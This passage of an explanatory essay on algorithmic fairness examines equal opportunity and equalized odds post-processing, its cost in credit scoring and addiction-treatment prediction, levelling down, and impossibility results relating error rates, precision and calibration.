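Post-processing was also much faster. Its linear program usually took a few seconds to solve, while the exponentiated gradient method, one of the two strongest rivals, took about ten times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting. Methods that changed the data did poorly, and learned fair representations never came close to the best combinations of accuracy and fairness.

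However, the best model to correct was sometimes one trained with a fairness method. In the main experiment with four groups, it was plain gradient boosting for income and public insurance, gradient boosting on data from the correlation remover for commuting time and employment, and gradient boosting trained with grid search for changes of address. In the last three cases, the fairness methods had produced more accurate scores. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computing time may explain some of this, and cite research in which fairness constraints improved learning from noisy data. The experiment therefore supports correcting the most accurate model available, even if it was trained with a fairness method, but doesn't show that a lender can ignore those methods when looking for an accurate model.

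Some of the 11 settings were also weak tests. With only two racial groups, the most accurate models for employment and changes of address already had gaps below 0.01, so there was almost nothing to correct. On the medical data, the confidence intervals were wide and could have hidden a real advantage for a rival method. Cruz and Hardt point out that scores may be further from Bayes optimal on small datasets, where Woodworth and colleagues' objection would matter most.

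The study also used only tabular data, not images or text. Gradient boosting predicts very well from tables, so its scores may be close to Bayes optimal there. The study tested equalized odds but didn't test equal opportunity separately, though a similar result seems likely because the theory treats the two criteria alike.

A lender can repeat the central comparison on its own data by training a fair model, unprocessing it and comparing its accuracy with that of the lender's ordinary model. If the fair model is clearly more accurate after unprocessing, the lender should correct that model's scores instead.

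### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later comparisons don't overturn this result, but none of them repeats the experiment with both the same base model and the same permitted gap for every method.

The most extensive benchmark is in Angelozzi and Arcolezi's *Where to Intervene?* (2026), which studied models trained on artificial records. A program generates these records from real ones and adds noise so that they reveal little about any individual. The benchmark used three real datasets, one simulated dataset, three types of classifier, 12 levels of privacy and 20 random seeds. The post-processing methods included the IBM toolkit's version of Hardt and colleagues' method. This version uses only yes/no predictions.

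Angelozzi and Arcolezi scored each result by its distance from perfect accuracy and zero disparity. They measured disparity as the gap in either true positive rates or acceptance rates, and also ran the scoring with the F1-score, another measure of predictive performance, in place of accuracy. In each of 11,088 comparisons, they took the better of two post-processing methods, Hardt and colleagues' and one that changes decisions near the classifier's threshold. In 72.8% of comparisons, the better of the two came closer to the ideal than the best method that changed the data, and in 79.2% it came closer than the best method that changed the training.

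The base models were comparable because the methods shared the same types of classifier, mostly at default settings, but the permitted gaps differed. Under this scoring, a rule with 80% accuracy and a gap of 0.10 beats one with 75% accuracy and a gap of 0.02, although a lender that must keep the gap below 0.05 could use only the second. The percentages also combine two post-processing methods, so they don't show how often Hardt and colleagues' rule would have won alone. Post-processing had another advantage in the main experiment, because the researchers fitted it on real records while the other methods learned from artificial ones. Their conclusions stayed the same when they fitted it on privacy-protected records instead.

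*Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) uses Hardt and colleagues' method as a baseline for a new training method called FairX. The base model for post-processing is the same type of neural network as the ordinary model, and all methods use the same data splits, with five-fold cross-validation, which removes most of the difference in base models. But the study tunes each method separately and applies post-processing to equalise the error rates as exactly as the data allow, so the methods may leave different gaps in error rates between groups. A rival could therefore be more accurate simply because its constraint is looser.

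Jiang and Dobriban's post-processing method starts from a trained classifier and uses explicit tolerances. On data about reoffending and income, it approximately satisfied demographic parity, equalized odds and equal precision at the same time. It changed few decisions, lost nearly as little accuracy as possible, and compared favourably with two earlier methods. This supports working directly with each group's ROC curve, as Hardt and colleagues did, but the test imposed three criteria at once, so it is only indirect evidence about equal opportunity alone.

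Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, come closest to separating the effect of when a method intervenes from how good the method is. They derived a training method and a post-processing method from the same theory of the best fair classifier, and proved that both approach the optimum as the data grow and the estimates improve. They tested both on four datasets, including one of face images, and traced how accuracy changed with the remaining gap. However, they compared each method only with others of the same type. They also excluded methods that use a person's group when making the decision, as Hardt and colleagues' method does.

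In a smaller experiment on exam and income data, Zhang and colleagues trained a model until its equalized odds gap fell below a set level, between 0.10 and 0.20, and then post-processed it. Combining the methods occasionally brought a slight improvement, but the results generally fell between those of the two methods used alone. This is a reason not to expect a two-step procedure to be more accurate on data like these. The experiment didn't directly test Woodworth and colleagues' remedy, whose second step uses group membership and mainly reduces the gap that training leaves on new people.

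## What did it cost in credit and in medicine, and who bore the cost?

Hardt and colleagues tested their criteria on American credit scores, with race as the protected attribute. The four groups were Asian, white non-Hispanic, Hispanic and black. The sample was 301,536 TransRisk scores from 2003, which came from the credit bureau TransUnion by way of a Federal Reserve report to Congress. The scores run from 300 to 850. A person counted as defaulting if they left a debt on any account unpaid for at least 90 days in the following 18 to 24 months.

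For each group, the researchers had only its size, its score distribution and the share of people at each score who did not default, which is all the data an oblivious criterion requires.

Hardt, Price and Srebro estimated the lender's costs from common practice. Lenders often required a score of 620 for their best rates, and 82% of people with that score did not default. If a lender breaks even at that score, lending to someone who defaults costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid. They then found the most profitable cutoffs under five rules.

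| Rule | What must be the same for every group | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing | 100% |
| Race-blind | The cutoff score | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | The share of non-defaulters who qualify | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | The shares of non-defaulters and of defaulters who qualify | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | The share of all people who qualify | 69.8% |

The race-blind rule cost the lender almost nothing, but black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify under it than white or Asian people who would not default. Demographic parity reversed this disadvantage. Equal opportunity removed it and cost the lender 7.2% of maximum profit, less than a quarter of what demographic parity cost.

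These percentages are better for ranking the criteria than for predicting a real lender's losses. Hardt and colleagues chose default on any account as the outcome because it is common enough to show the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds. At a score of 620, the chance of defaulting on a particular new loan was only about 2%. They also measured profit on the same data they used to set the cutoffs.

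### Why equalized odds cost more

The scores predicted default best for white people, the largest group. Under equal opportunity, the lender can use that accuracy to turn away white applicants who would default. Equalized odds forbids this, because white defaulters would then find it harder to get a loan than defaulters in other groups. Under equalized odds, the lender has to treat every group's scores as if they were no more informative than the scores of the worst-predicted group. The lender also lends more cautiously, so in all four groups, people who would repay find it slightly harder to get a loan.

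The size of the worst-predicted group affects the number of added errors much less under equalized odds than under equal opportunity. In the running example, a lender that uses the scores and counts both types of error equally makes 250 errors with no fairness condition. Equal opportunity adds 30 errors and equalized odds adds 110. If group 1 had 50 people instead of 500, with the same rates, equal opportunity would add only three errors. Equalized odds would still add 83, because 80 of them come from worse decisions in group 0.

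### The argument that the lender pays

Hardt and colleagues argued that this cost gives the lender a reason to collect better data. For example, a lender that only maximises profit may not find it worthwhile to make good predictions for a small group. Under equal opportunity, poor predictions for that group lead the lender to make more bad loans rather than refuse more creditworthy people.

The running example shows how large the incentive could be, given the dollar costs assumed earlier and the same assumption that payment records would help the lender identify the qualified people among the 150 in group 1 who score 0.4.

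With no fairness condition, the records cut the cost of the lender's errors from $119,000 to $116,500, a saving of $2,500. Under equal opportunity, they cut it from about $154,300 to $119,400, a saving of about $34,900. The same records are therefore worth about 14 times as much to a lender bound by equal opportunity.

The argument is weaker about who is harmed in the meantime. The credit-score study counts a loan to someone who defaults only as a loss to the lender, although the borrower suffers too. When the lender picks the most profitable pair of cutoffs, it also generally lowers one group's and raises the other's, so some people in the second group who would have repaid no longer qualify.

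### Lower cutoffs in lower-income neighbourhoods

Meursault, Moulton and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia examined both kinds of cost with more recent data in *One Threshold Doesn’t Fit All* (2022). They compared people in low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods with people elsewhere. A neighbourhood counts as low- or moderate-income if its median income is below 80% of the median for the surrounding metropolitan area, or for the state if it lies outside one.

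The study followed a random 1% of the people in a national panel of credit records, which covers 5% of Americans with a credit file, from 2000 to 2021. It excluded anyone already in default. Of the people up to date with their payments, 14% in lower-income neighbourhoods defaulted within two years, compared with 7.8% elsewhere.

Meursault and colleagues trained two models to predict default, using logistic regression, the traditional technique for credit scoring, and XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting. They retrained both every two years and tested them on later periods. Neither model used a person's neighbourhood as an input, but both predicted less accurately in lower-income areas.

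With a single cutoff, XGBoost accepted 85% of creditworthy people in lower-income neighbourhoods and 91% of those in other neighbourhoods. Lowering the cutoff for lower-income neighbourhoods raised the rate there to about 91%. These rates come from the data used to set the cutoffs, in the last of the study's eight periods.

To estimate the lender's cost, the researchers assumed that four repaid loans make up for one default. Across the test periods, removing the gap lowered simulated profit by about 0.6%. The figure in the credit-score study was 7.2%, but the two aren't directly comparable because the studies used different groups, populations and baselines.

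Borrowers also bore part of the cost. In lower-income neighbourhoods, the share of people who would get a loan and repay it rose from 58.6% to 68.2%, and the share who would get one and default rose from 2.3% to 4.1%. That is more than five additional repaid loans for each additional default. The Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning*, an online summary of the research, describes how a default can lead to aggressive debt collection, sometimes through the courts, and a lower credit score that makes it harder to borrow again.

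These shares don't fit the reported loss of profit. If the profit from four good loans covers the loss from one default, a lender that gains more than five good loans for each default should make more money. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that the lender's cost was small, but not of its exact size.

The results give only limited support to the incentive argument. A lender that switched from logistic regression to XGBoost and lowered its cutoffs at the same time would remove a gap of seven percentage points and still raise its profit from just under 990 to just under 995, on a scale where the highest profit is 1,000. But XGBoost was more profitable at every level of fairness, including none, so the lender would have had a reason to switch anyway. The incentive argument requires the fairness condition to make the better model more valuable, as it does in the running example. Meursault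 and colleagues suggest that lenders might respond by investing in better data, but they studied hypothetical lenders, so they couldn't observe a response.

### Predicting who will leave addiction treatment

In medicine, a "positive" prediction is often a warning, which changes who gains from equal rates. Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, studied US outpatients taking medication for opioid addiction, such as methadone or buprenorphine. Many of these patients stop treatment early, which raises their risk of relapse and overdose. A clinic could use predictions to decide who gets reminders, counselling or help with transport.

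The data covered 366,825 courses of treatment that ended between 2015 and 2019. Patients dropped out of 54% of them, and 39% lasted more than 180 days. Wang and colleagues trained four types of model to predict each outcome from information collected at admission, then compared error rates by race, ethnicity, age and sex. The comparison by race covered only white and black patients.

They tested three corrections. Reweighing changes how much each record counts in training, and exponentiated gradient builds a fairness constraint into training. The third, Threshold Optimizer, is a version of Hardt and colleagues' method for scores. The table shows the results for predicting who would drop out with gradient boosting, the most accurate uncorrected model.

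| Correction | Dropouts flagged, white | Dropouts flagged, black | Others wrongly flagged, white | Others wrongly flagged, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 79% | 30% | 57% |
| Reweighing | 60% | 61% | 34% | 37% |
| Exponentiated gradient | 75% | 76% | 50% | 54% |
| Threshold Optimizer | 62% | 62% | 37% | 38% |

Threshold Optimizer almost eliminated both gaps, while overall accuracy fell only from 62.6% to 62.4%. Equalized odds reduced accuracy so little here because the model ranked patients about equally well in both groups. The area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking) was 0.69 for white patients and 0.67 for black patients. The original gaps arose mainly because a single threshold fell at different points on two similar curves, so the correction could close them without discarding much information.

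Whether black patients gained depends on what the clinic does with a flag. If a flag brings extra support, 17 fewer of every 100 black patients who were going to drop out would receive it. If it mainly brings unnecessary monitoring or stigma, black patients benefit, because the share wrongly flagged fell by 19 percentage points. For white patients, both correct and wrong flags became more common. Wang and colleagues used past records, so they couldn't observe how clinics would use the flags or whether patients would do better.

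The correction had larger drawbacks when the model predicted who would stay beyond 180 days. Before the correction, the model identified 67% of the patients over 55 who stayed that long, but only 29% of those aged 25 to 54. Threshold Optimizer brought both rates to about 65%. But the share of patients wrongly predicted to stay rose from 11% to 41% among those aged 25 to 54, and remained above 40% among those over 55. Overall accuracy fell from 65.9% to 61.4%, the same accuracy a clinic would get by predicting that nobody stays.

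Much of that loss was probably avoidable. Exponentiated gradient reduced the age gaps to under three percentage points and kept accuracy at 65.4%, mainly by predicting far fewer long stays among older patients. Threshold Optimizer predicted far more long stays among younger patients and only slightly fewer among the over-55s. Wang and colleagues may have fitted Threshold Optimizer with an objective such as balanced accuracy, which gives the less common outcome extra weight.

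Threshold Optimizer also failed on a neural network, where it only reduced the gap between black and white patients in the rate of wrong dropout flags from 28 points to 20. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network's scores were too close to 0 or 1 for a change of threshold to have much effect. But the method can randomise among people with the same score, so such scores shouldn't prevent the correction from working. The more likely explanation is how they applied the tool to this model.

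### When someone else controls the model

*Fairness Theatre*, the study of student predictions discussed earlier, examines the case of a college that buys its predictions from a vendor, and so can correct them but can't improve the model behind them. The study concerns education, not medicine, but the predictions have a similar purpose to those in the addiction study, since advisers contact the students who are predicted to struggle.

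The researchers couldn't experiment on the vendor's system, so they built a substitute from 168,550 student records at a public college in Ontario. They treated the substitute as if they could see only its outputs, and tried six corrections on 42,138 students whose records they had set aside. Hardt and colleagues' method was not among the six. The table compares domestic and international students under three of them. A positive prediction here means the student is expected to succeed, so a false positive is a struggling student whom the advisers miss.

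| Correction | Predicted to succeed: domestic / international | Successful students correctly identified: domestic / international | Struggling students missed: domestic / international |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% / 92% | 92% / 98% | 44% / 56% |
| Reject option | 71% / 92% | 88% / 98% | 38% / 58% |
| Bias mitigation | 76% / 96% | 92% / 99% | 44% / 77% |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction | 47% / 44% | 63% / 50% | 16% / 9% |

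Reject option and bias mitigation both widened the gap in predicted success from 16 percentage points to about 20, because the researchers' own implementations treated the smaller group as disadvantaged. That group was international students, even though the model already predicted success for them more often.

When the researchers instead favoured the group with the lower rate of predicted success, reject option narrowed the gap to 8.6 points but missed 50% of struggling domestic students, up from 44%. With the same choice of group, bias mitigation changed no predictions.

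The finding that these tools helped the group already better off is correct if the benefit is a prediction of success. But the published rates imply that about 84% of international students and 66% of domestic students succeeded, so the original gap in predictions was no larger than the real difference. If the benefit is instead an adviser's help, bias mitigation harmed international students, because advisers missed 77% of those who were struggling, up from 56%.

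Hardt and colleagues' method can't make this mistake, because it calculates each group's error rates from the data and doesn't need to label any group as disadvantaged. But it could still produce the result that modification with bias scores, another of the six corrections, gave for gender. That correction predicted success for nearly everyone, so the true positive rates for women and men were almost equal, at more than 99%. The share of struggling students whom advisers missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men.

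The argument that poor predictions hurt the decision maker fails in this case. The college's advisers would have fewer students to contact, and struggling students would be harmed. Even if the college wanted a better model, only the vendor could build one.

### Equality by making people worse off

Levelling down is possible because requiring two rates to be equal doesn't set how high they should be. Group-balanced conformal prediction levelled down both groups of students. It aimed to predict success for half of each group, so it correctly identified far fewer successful students in either one. It would also have put about half of all students on the advisers' lists, far more than the advisers could contact.

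A lender can level down without bad intentions. In the running example, levelling down is the cheapest way to satisfy equal opportunity at the assumed dollar costs, even when the lender uses the scores.

| Lender's rule | Cost of errors | Qualified people accepted, group 0 | Qualified people accepted, group 1 | Unqualified people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness condition | $119,000 | 540 | 120 | 110 |
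| Equal opportunity at the lowest cost | $154,300 | 360 | 120 | 83 |
| Equal opportunity with group 0 unchanged | $164,000 | 540 | 180 | 200 |
| Equal opportunity with payment records | $119,400 | 525 | 175 | 128 |

Under the cheapest rule, 180 people in group 0 who would have repaid lose their loans, and nobody in group 1 gains one. The rule costs the lender about $35,300. It is hard to see whom it helps, though a defender of equal opportunity could reply that equal treatment matters in itself.

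One remedy is to leave the better-off group's cutoff unchanged and lower only the other group's. Meursault and colleagues did this because Hardt and colleagues' original method would have slightly raised the cutoff outside lower-income neighbourhoods. In the running example, this remedy costs the lender about $9,700 more than levelling down. It gives loans to 60 more qualified people in group 1, but also to 90 more people there who will default. Meursault and colleagues write that neither group is worse off under their approach. This is true of approval rates, though some individual borrowers are worse off.

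The lender can also relax the constraint. Meursault and colleagues tried moving the cutoff for lower-income neighbourhoods only a third or two thirds of the way, which reduced both the benefit and the cost. In the running example, the effect depends on which group the lender adjusts. If it takes the cheapest route, levelling down group 0, and allows a gap of ten percentage points, 60 of the 180 people in group 0 keep their loans, but group 1, which the correction was supposed to help, still gains nothing.

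With better data, in this case payment records, the lender accepts 55 more qualified people in group 1 than it did originally and only 15 fewer in group 0. Its errors cost almost the same as they did with no fairness condition and no records. A better model trained on the same data can also help, as XGBoost did in the Philadelphia study, although the gap between neighbourhoods remained until the researchers changed the cutoffs.

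Hardt and colleagues warned that the corrected rule may predict poorly, and may perform much worse than the original, even when it is close to the best rule that satisfies the criterion. They advised investing in better features and more data first, and applying the correction only when that is no longer an option. The Ontario college doesn't have that option while its contract keeps the model out of reach. A lender that builds its own scores usually does, but its applicants may wait years for the better data, and the lender could use the correction in the meantime.

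## What can a rule based only on group and prediction not detect or repair?

Equal opportunity and equalized odds are oblivious criteria, meaning they depend only on the joint distribution of target, group and prediction. Anyone with those three columns of data can check them, even if a vendor keeps the model secret. But two lenders with the same joint distribution will always get the same result, even if one relies on ancestry and the other on income. Hardt and colleagues proved that such pairs exist, and their proof applies to every oblivious criterion, including demographic parity and calibration within groups.

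### Two scenarios with the same statistics

Proposition 6.1 compares two imaginary populations. In Scenario I, one feature, X₁, reveals a person's group, as the language spoken at home might. Another, X₂, which might be a record of financial activity, is related to group only through the target, repayment. One group repays more often, so the best score uses both features. People in that group get extra points for belonging to it, which looks like profiling.

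In Scenario II, repayment depends directly on a single feature, X₃, such as income. Income differs between the groups, but among people with the same income, knowing their group doesn't help predict repayment. The best score uses income alone, which doesn't look discriminatory.

Hardt and colleagues chose distributions that make these two scenarios statistically identical. They coded both the group and the target as −1 or 1 and made the groups equally large. In Scenario I:

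- P(Y = y | A = a) = 1/(1 + e^(−2ay)), so about 88% of group 1 and 12% of group −1 are qualified.
- X₁ = A, and X₂ is Y plus random noise from a standard normal distribution.
- The best score is R* = A + X₂, and the best score that satisfies equalized odds is R̃ = X₂.

In Scenario II:

- In group a, X₃ comes from a normal distribution with mean a + 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2a)), and otherwise from one with mean a − 1. Both have variance 1.
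- P(Y = y | X₃ = x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2yx)).
- The best score is R* = X₃, and the best score that satisfies equalized odds is R̃ = X₃ − A.

In Scenario I, R* equals A + Y plus noise. Within group a, it therefore has mean a + 1 for qualified people and a − 1 for unqualified people, in the same proportions that Scenario II specifies for X₃. So the group and the best score have the same joint distribution in both scenarios.

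The target Y also depends on A and R* in the same way in both scenarios. In Scenario I, the log-odds that a member of group a is qualified are 2a before the lender sees the score. A score of r adds 2(r − a), which comes from the ratio of the two normal densities. The total is 2r in either group, as in Scenario II. Since R̃ equals R* − A in both scenarios, the joint distribution of Y, A, R* and R̃ is also the same in both.

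Suppose a lender weights both kinds of error equally and accepts everyone with R* above 0. In either scenario, it accepts 98% of qualified people in group 1 and 50% in group −1. If it uses R̃ instead, it accepts 84% of qualified people and 16% of unqualified people in each group, and its error rate rises from 8% to 16%. The lender makes this correction in Scenario I by ignoring the group, and in Scenario II by requiring a higher income from members of group 1. Hardt and colleagues describe the second case as a kind of affirmative action, and defend it with the same argument about incentives that they make for their criteria in general.

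Seeing the features wouldn't settle which scenario applies. A dataset could contain all three features, with X₃ equal to X₁ + X₂, and both causal explanations would fit it. The lender needs to know what the features mean and what causes what. For example, raising people's incomes would make them more likely to repay in Scenario II, but improving someone's financial record in Scenario I might not affect repayment.

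Even that knowledge may not show which score is fair, because using group membership directly isn't always harmful. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel give an example in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, gave gender-neutral scores in Broward County, Florida. Among people who scored seven, fewer than 50% of women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. A score that took sex into account would have avoided overstating women's risk.

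### When the recorded outcome is wrong

The method treats the recorded outcome as the truth. Hardt and colleagues warn that the measurement of this outcome may be biased, and advise users to examine how they define and collect it. If they don't, the correction can appear to succeed while leaving a large gap between groups.

Suppose that 100 of the 300 people recorded as unqualified in group 1 would have repaid. The model was trained on the same faulty records, so it gave all 100 a score of 0.1. The lender lowers group 1's threshold to 0.3, and its records show a true positive rate of 0.9 in both groups. But group 1 really has 300 qualified people, and the lender accepts only 180 of them, so the real rate is 0.6. The cruder rule based on the yes/no prediction would do better, because it accepts a random three quarters of the people the classifier refused, which brings the real rate to 0.85.

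Missing outcomes cause a similar problem. A lender usually finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it has to guess the outcomes of those it refused. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the measured true positive rate is then the real rate multiplied by

κ = (share of people who are qualified) / (share labelled as qualified),

which can differ between groups. In the running example, suppose the lender labels everyone it refused as unqualified. Then κ is 600/540 in group 0 and 200/120 in group 1, and the measured true positive rate is exactly 1 in both groups. The same would happen with any classifier, so the lender would always appear to satisfy equal opportunity.

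### When the decision changes the outcome

A prediction can also lead to help that prevents the predicted outcome. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, give the example of a school district that assigns tutors to students at risk of failing. Without a tutor, 40% of minority students and 20% of majority students would fail. Before the district adopts a prediction tool, 60% of the minority students who need a tutor get one, compared with 40% in the majority.

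Suppose a tool flags 80% of students who fail and 10% of students who pass, in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds on the recorded outcomes. But the records count a student who passed thanks to a tutor as a success, so the tool is unlikely to flag similar students in future. If tutoring always worked, the tool would flag only 38% of the minority students who need a tutor and 52% of the majority students who do. A district that gave tutors only to flagged students would therefore help fewer of the minority students who need one than before.

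Mishler and colleagues replace the recorded outcome with Y⁰, the outcome a person would have had without the intervention. Counterfactual equalized odds requires equal error rates with respect to Y⁰. The linear program still has four probabilities as its unknowns, and both the loss and the gaps between groups are still linear in them. Only the coefficients change. In this setting a positive prediction is a warning, and the counterfactual false positive rate in group a is

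E[Ŷ·(1 − μ) | A = a] / E[1 − μ | A = a],

where μ is the probability of the bad outcome without the intervention, given the person's group, features and original prediction. Fitting the rule therefore requires features that the original method didn't need, although applying it still requires only the group and the prediction.

Mishler and colleagues estimate the coefficients by combining a model of the outcome with a model of who receives the intervention. Apart from sampling error, the error in the coefficients depends on the product of the two models' errors, so two moderately accurate models can be enough. But the method assumes that nothing outside the data influenced both the intervention and the outcome. If judges detained defendants because of something they saw in court that also predicted reoffending, the estimates would be wrong, and no one could tell from the data.

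Mishler and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS scores for 5,278 black and white defendants, allowing gaps of up to 0.05. The rates below concern what defendants would have done if released.

| | Black defendants, before → after | White defendants, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Would not reoffend, but labelled high risk | 43% → 39% | 24% → 42% |
| Would reoffend, but labelled low risk | 30% → 36% | 53% → 41% |

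The correction changed 9% of the labels and raised the error rate from 36% to 39%. It nearly closed the gap in wrongful high-risk labels, but mostly by giving more of them to white defendants. Mishler and colleagues present the results as an illustration of the method, not as findings about COMPAS. The data didn't show who was released before trial, so they counted anyone who left jail within three days as released. They could adjust only for sex, age, prior crimes and the seriousness of the charge.

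### The conflict with equal precision and calibration

The precision of a lender's acceptances is the share of accepted people who are qualified. Equalizing true positive rates can make precision very unequal.

| Rule in the running example | Precision, group 0 | Precision, group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 87% | 80% |
| Equal opportunity, from the yes/no prediction | 87% | 44% |
| Equal opportunity, from the banded score | 87% | 60% |
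| Equalized odds, from the banded score | 77% | 60% |

A loan officer who knew these figures would have reason to trust an approval less if the applicant belonged to group 1.

Alexandra Chouldechova proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that equal precision and equal error rates are incompatible when the groups have different shares of qualified people. One can see why by writing precision as odds:

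precision / (1 − precision) = (qualified / unqualified) × (TPR / FPR).

The ratio of qualified to unqualified people is 1.5 in group 0 and two thirds in group 1. If both groups have the same true and false positive rates, the odds that a person with a positive prediction is qualified are 2.25 times as high in group 0 as in group 1, unless the false positive rate is zero.

Equal opportunity doesn't constrain false positive rates, so a rule can satisfy it and also have equal precision across groups, but it will make many more errors. Even with the score, the most accurate rule that does both has a true positive rate of 0.6 and a precision of 80% in each group. It makes 440 errors, compared with 280 under equal opportunity alone, because the lender has to deliberately make worse decisions in group 0.

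A related conflict applies to scores. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered three conditions: calibration within groups, equal average scores across groups for qualified people, and equal average scores across groups for unqualified people. They proved that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same share of qualified people. A score that nearly meets all three must come close to one of those cases. The dispute over COMPAS involved the same conflict, with critics pointing to its unequal errors and defenders replying that it was calibrated.

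The proof is short. If a score is calibrated, its average in a group equals the share of qualified people there, μ. It follows that

μ × (1 − average score of the qualified) = (1 − μ) × (average score of the unqualified).

If two groups have the same two averages but different values of μ, the equation can hold for both groups only if each side is zero. Every qualified person then scores 1 and every unqualified person scores 0. In the running example, where the score is calibrated, qualified people have an average score of 0.80 in group 0 and 0.61 in group 1.

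Correcting the decisions doesn't change the calibration of the score they are based on. A lender can keep a calibrated score for pricing loans or forecasting losses and use different thresholds to approve them. It has to choose between the criteria only if it wants the score itself to satisfy equalized odds, or wants approval to imply the same chance of repayment in both groups.

In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) found that a calibrated score can satisfy only part of equalized odds: it can equalize one measure of error across groups, such as the average score of qualified people. If the original scores can't be improved, the best way to do this is to replace the scores of a random share of the better-predicted group with that group's average. In the running example, the lender would have to do this to 95% of group 0, making the score almost useless there.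 On COMPAS data, Pleiss and colleagues couldn't equalize even the false positive measure, because no calibrated score for the better-predicted group could have as much error as the other group's score.

### Two ways around the conflict

A lender could decide that equal precision matters more. In *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, Benger and Ligett (2026) solve this problem for a stricter requirement called sufficiency. The share of qualified people must be the same in every group among those the lender accepts, and also among those it refuses. A calibrated score doesn't guarantee this, because a threshold combines people with different scores, and the mix differs between groups.

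Their method resembles Hardt and colleagues'. They find every achievable pair of these two shares for each group, then choose the best pair that is achievable in every group. In the running example, the most accurate such rule makes 320 errors. The lender keeps its original decisions in group 1 and makes less accurate ones in group 0, which lowers precision there to 80%. The lender still accepts only 60% of qualified people in group 1, so the rule does nothing for the people equal opportunity is meant to help.

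On American credit scores, Benger and Ligett's rule reduced accuracy from 88.2% to 86.8%. It raised precision for black people from 79% to 91%, the same as for white people, whose precision stayed at 91%. With more groups, the regions are less likely to overlap, so an exact solution may not exist.

Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, take a different approach. The impossibility results assume that the groups' shares of qualified people are fixed. But if people can choose whether to comply with a requirement, the rewards for compliance affect those shares. In their model, a person complies if the cost of doing so is at most

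r × (TPR − FPR),

where r, the stakes, is how much a favourable decision is worth. The institution first equalizes the error rates by randomized post-processing. It then sets a different r for each group so that equal shares comply, which makes precision equal too.

This moves the inequality from the decisions to their consequences. Suppose compliance costs one unit more in group 1 than in group 0, and both groups have a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.4. A favourable decision must then be worth two units more in group 1. For a lender, that could mean offering approved borrowers in group 1 better terms. Penn and Patty show that equal stakes are sometimes enough, but not if compliance costs are systematically higher in one group. They prove that such a scheme exists, but the proof isn't evidence that people would respond as the model predicts. The result also doesn't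 apply to things people can't change in response to the rule, such as a medical diagnosis or a past crime.

### Do unequal error rates show unfair treatment?

Corbett-Davies and Goel have a more fundamental objection to error-rate criteria. They consider a lender that knows each applicant's true probability of repaying and accepts everyone above the same threshold. If errors cost the same for everyone, this rule makes the best decision for each applicant and holds them all to one standard. But its error rates will generally differ between groups, because they depend on how far people are from the threshold as well as on where the threshold is.

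In the running example, a threshold of 0.5 produces true positive rates of 0.9 and 0.6. If the scores are the true probabilities, this gap arises because a larger share of the qualified people in group 1 have low scores, and the lender can't distinguish them from people who will default. The lender isn't being stricter with group 1. Precision also depends on the distribution of risk, so the same objection applies to equal precision.

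The lender could even close the gap without changing any of its decisions. If it attracted 600 more applicants from group 1 who were certain to repay, and accepted them all, the group's true positive rate would rise from 120/200 to 720/800, which is 0.9. The 80 qualified people it had refused would still have no loans. The survey *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) reports a more troubling example, in which police could lower a risk tool's false positive rate by arresting more innocent people whom the tool would classify as low risk.

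Enforcing equal error rates can also hurt the people it is meant to help. A default harms the borrower as well as the lender, so if a lender lowers its threshold for one group, much of the harm from the additional defaults falls on that group. In a later, expanded version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues argue that several popular fairness criteria could lead a college to admit a class that is both less diverse and less well prepared than it could have admitted otherwise. They recommend that designers weigh the consequences of a policy directly. They also note that a 2019 Idaho bill, which didn't pass, would have required equal error rates from tools that assess defendants before trial.

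This argument depends heavily on the scores being close to the true probabilities. Suppose again that payment records would help the lender identify 55 of the 60 qualified people in group 1 who score 0.4. With the records, the same threshold of 0.5 would give group 1 a true positive rate of 0.875, almost equal to group 0's. Most of the original gap would have come from poor information about group 1, not from real differences in risk. The lender couldn't have learned this from the error rates alone, but they would have been a reason to investigate.

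Hardt and colleagues recommend using their criteria to flag possible problems, since a violation can reveal concerns "that require further scrutiny". They write that neither satisfying nor violating the criteria proves whether a system is fair. Corbett-Davies and Goel's objection is much weaker against using the criteria as a flag than against a law that requires equal rates whatever the cause of the gap.

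Mishler and colleagues also give a reason to prefer equalized odds to equal precision. Suppose officials base their decisions on the tool and on other information, and that this other information is unrelated to group among people with the same outcome. Then equal error rates in the tool carry over to the decisions, but equal precision may not. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a single threshold may be wrong when an error does more social harm in one group, or when a lender can't afford to serve every qualified applicant.

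### What equal opportunity leaves free

Equal opportunity does not constrain false positive rates, which end up at 20% and 77.5% when the lender corrects the yes/no prediction. It also does not constrain the level of the true positive rate. *Fairness Theatre* relaxed its limit on the gap between residency groups' true positive rates from 0.05 to 0.10 because one correction could meet the 0.05 limit only by predicting success for nobody.

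The rule can also leave gaps within a group. Suppose half of the 200 qualified people in group 1 are women, and the original classifier accepted 80 of the qualified men and 40 of the qualified women. The lottery then accepts three quarters of those it rejected, for totals of 95 men and 85 women. The group's overall rate is 0.9, as required, but qualified women are three times as likely as qualified men to be rejected. A derived predictor can't correct this, because it doesn't use sex.

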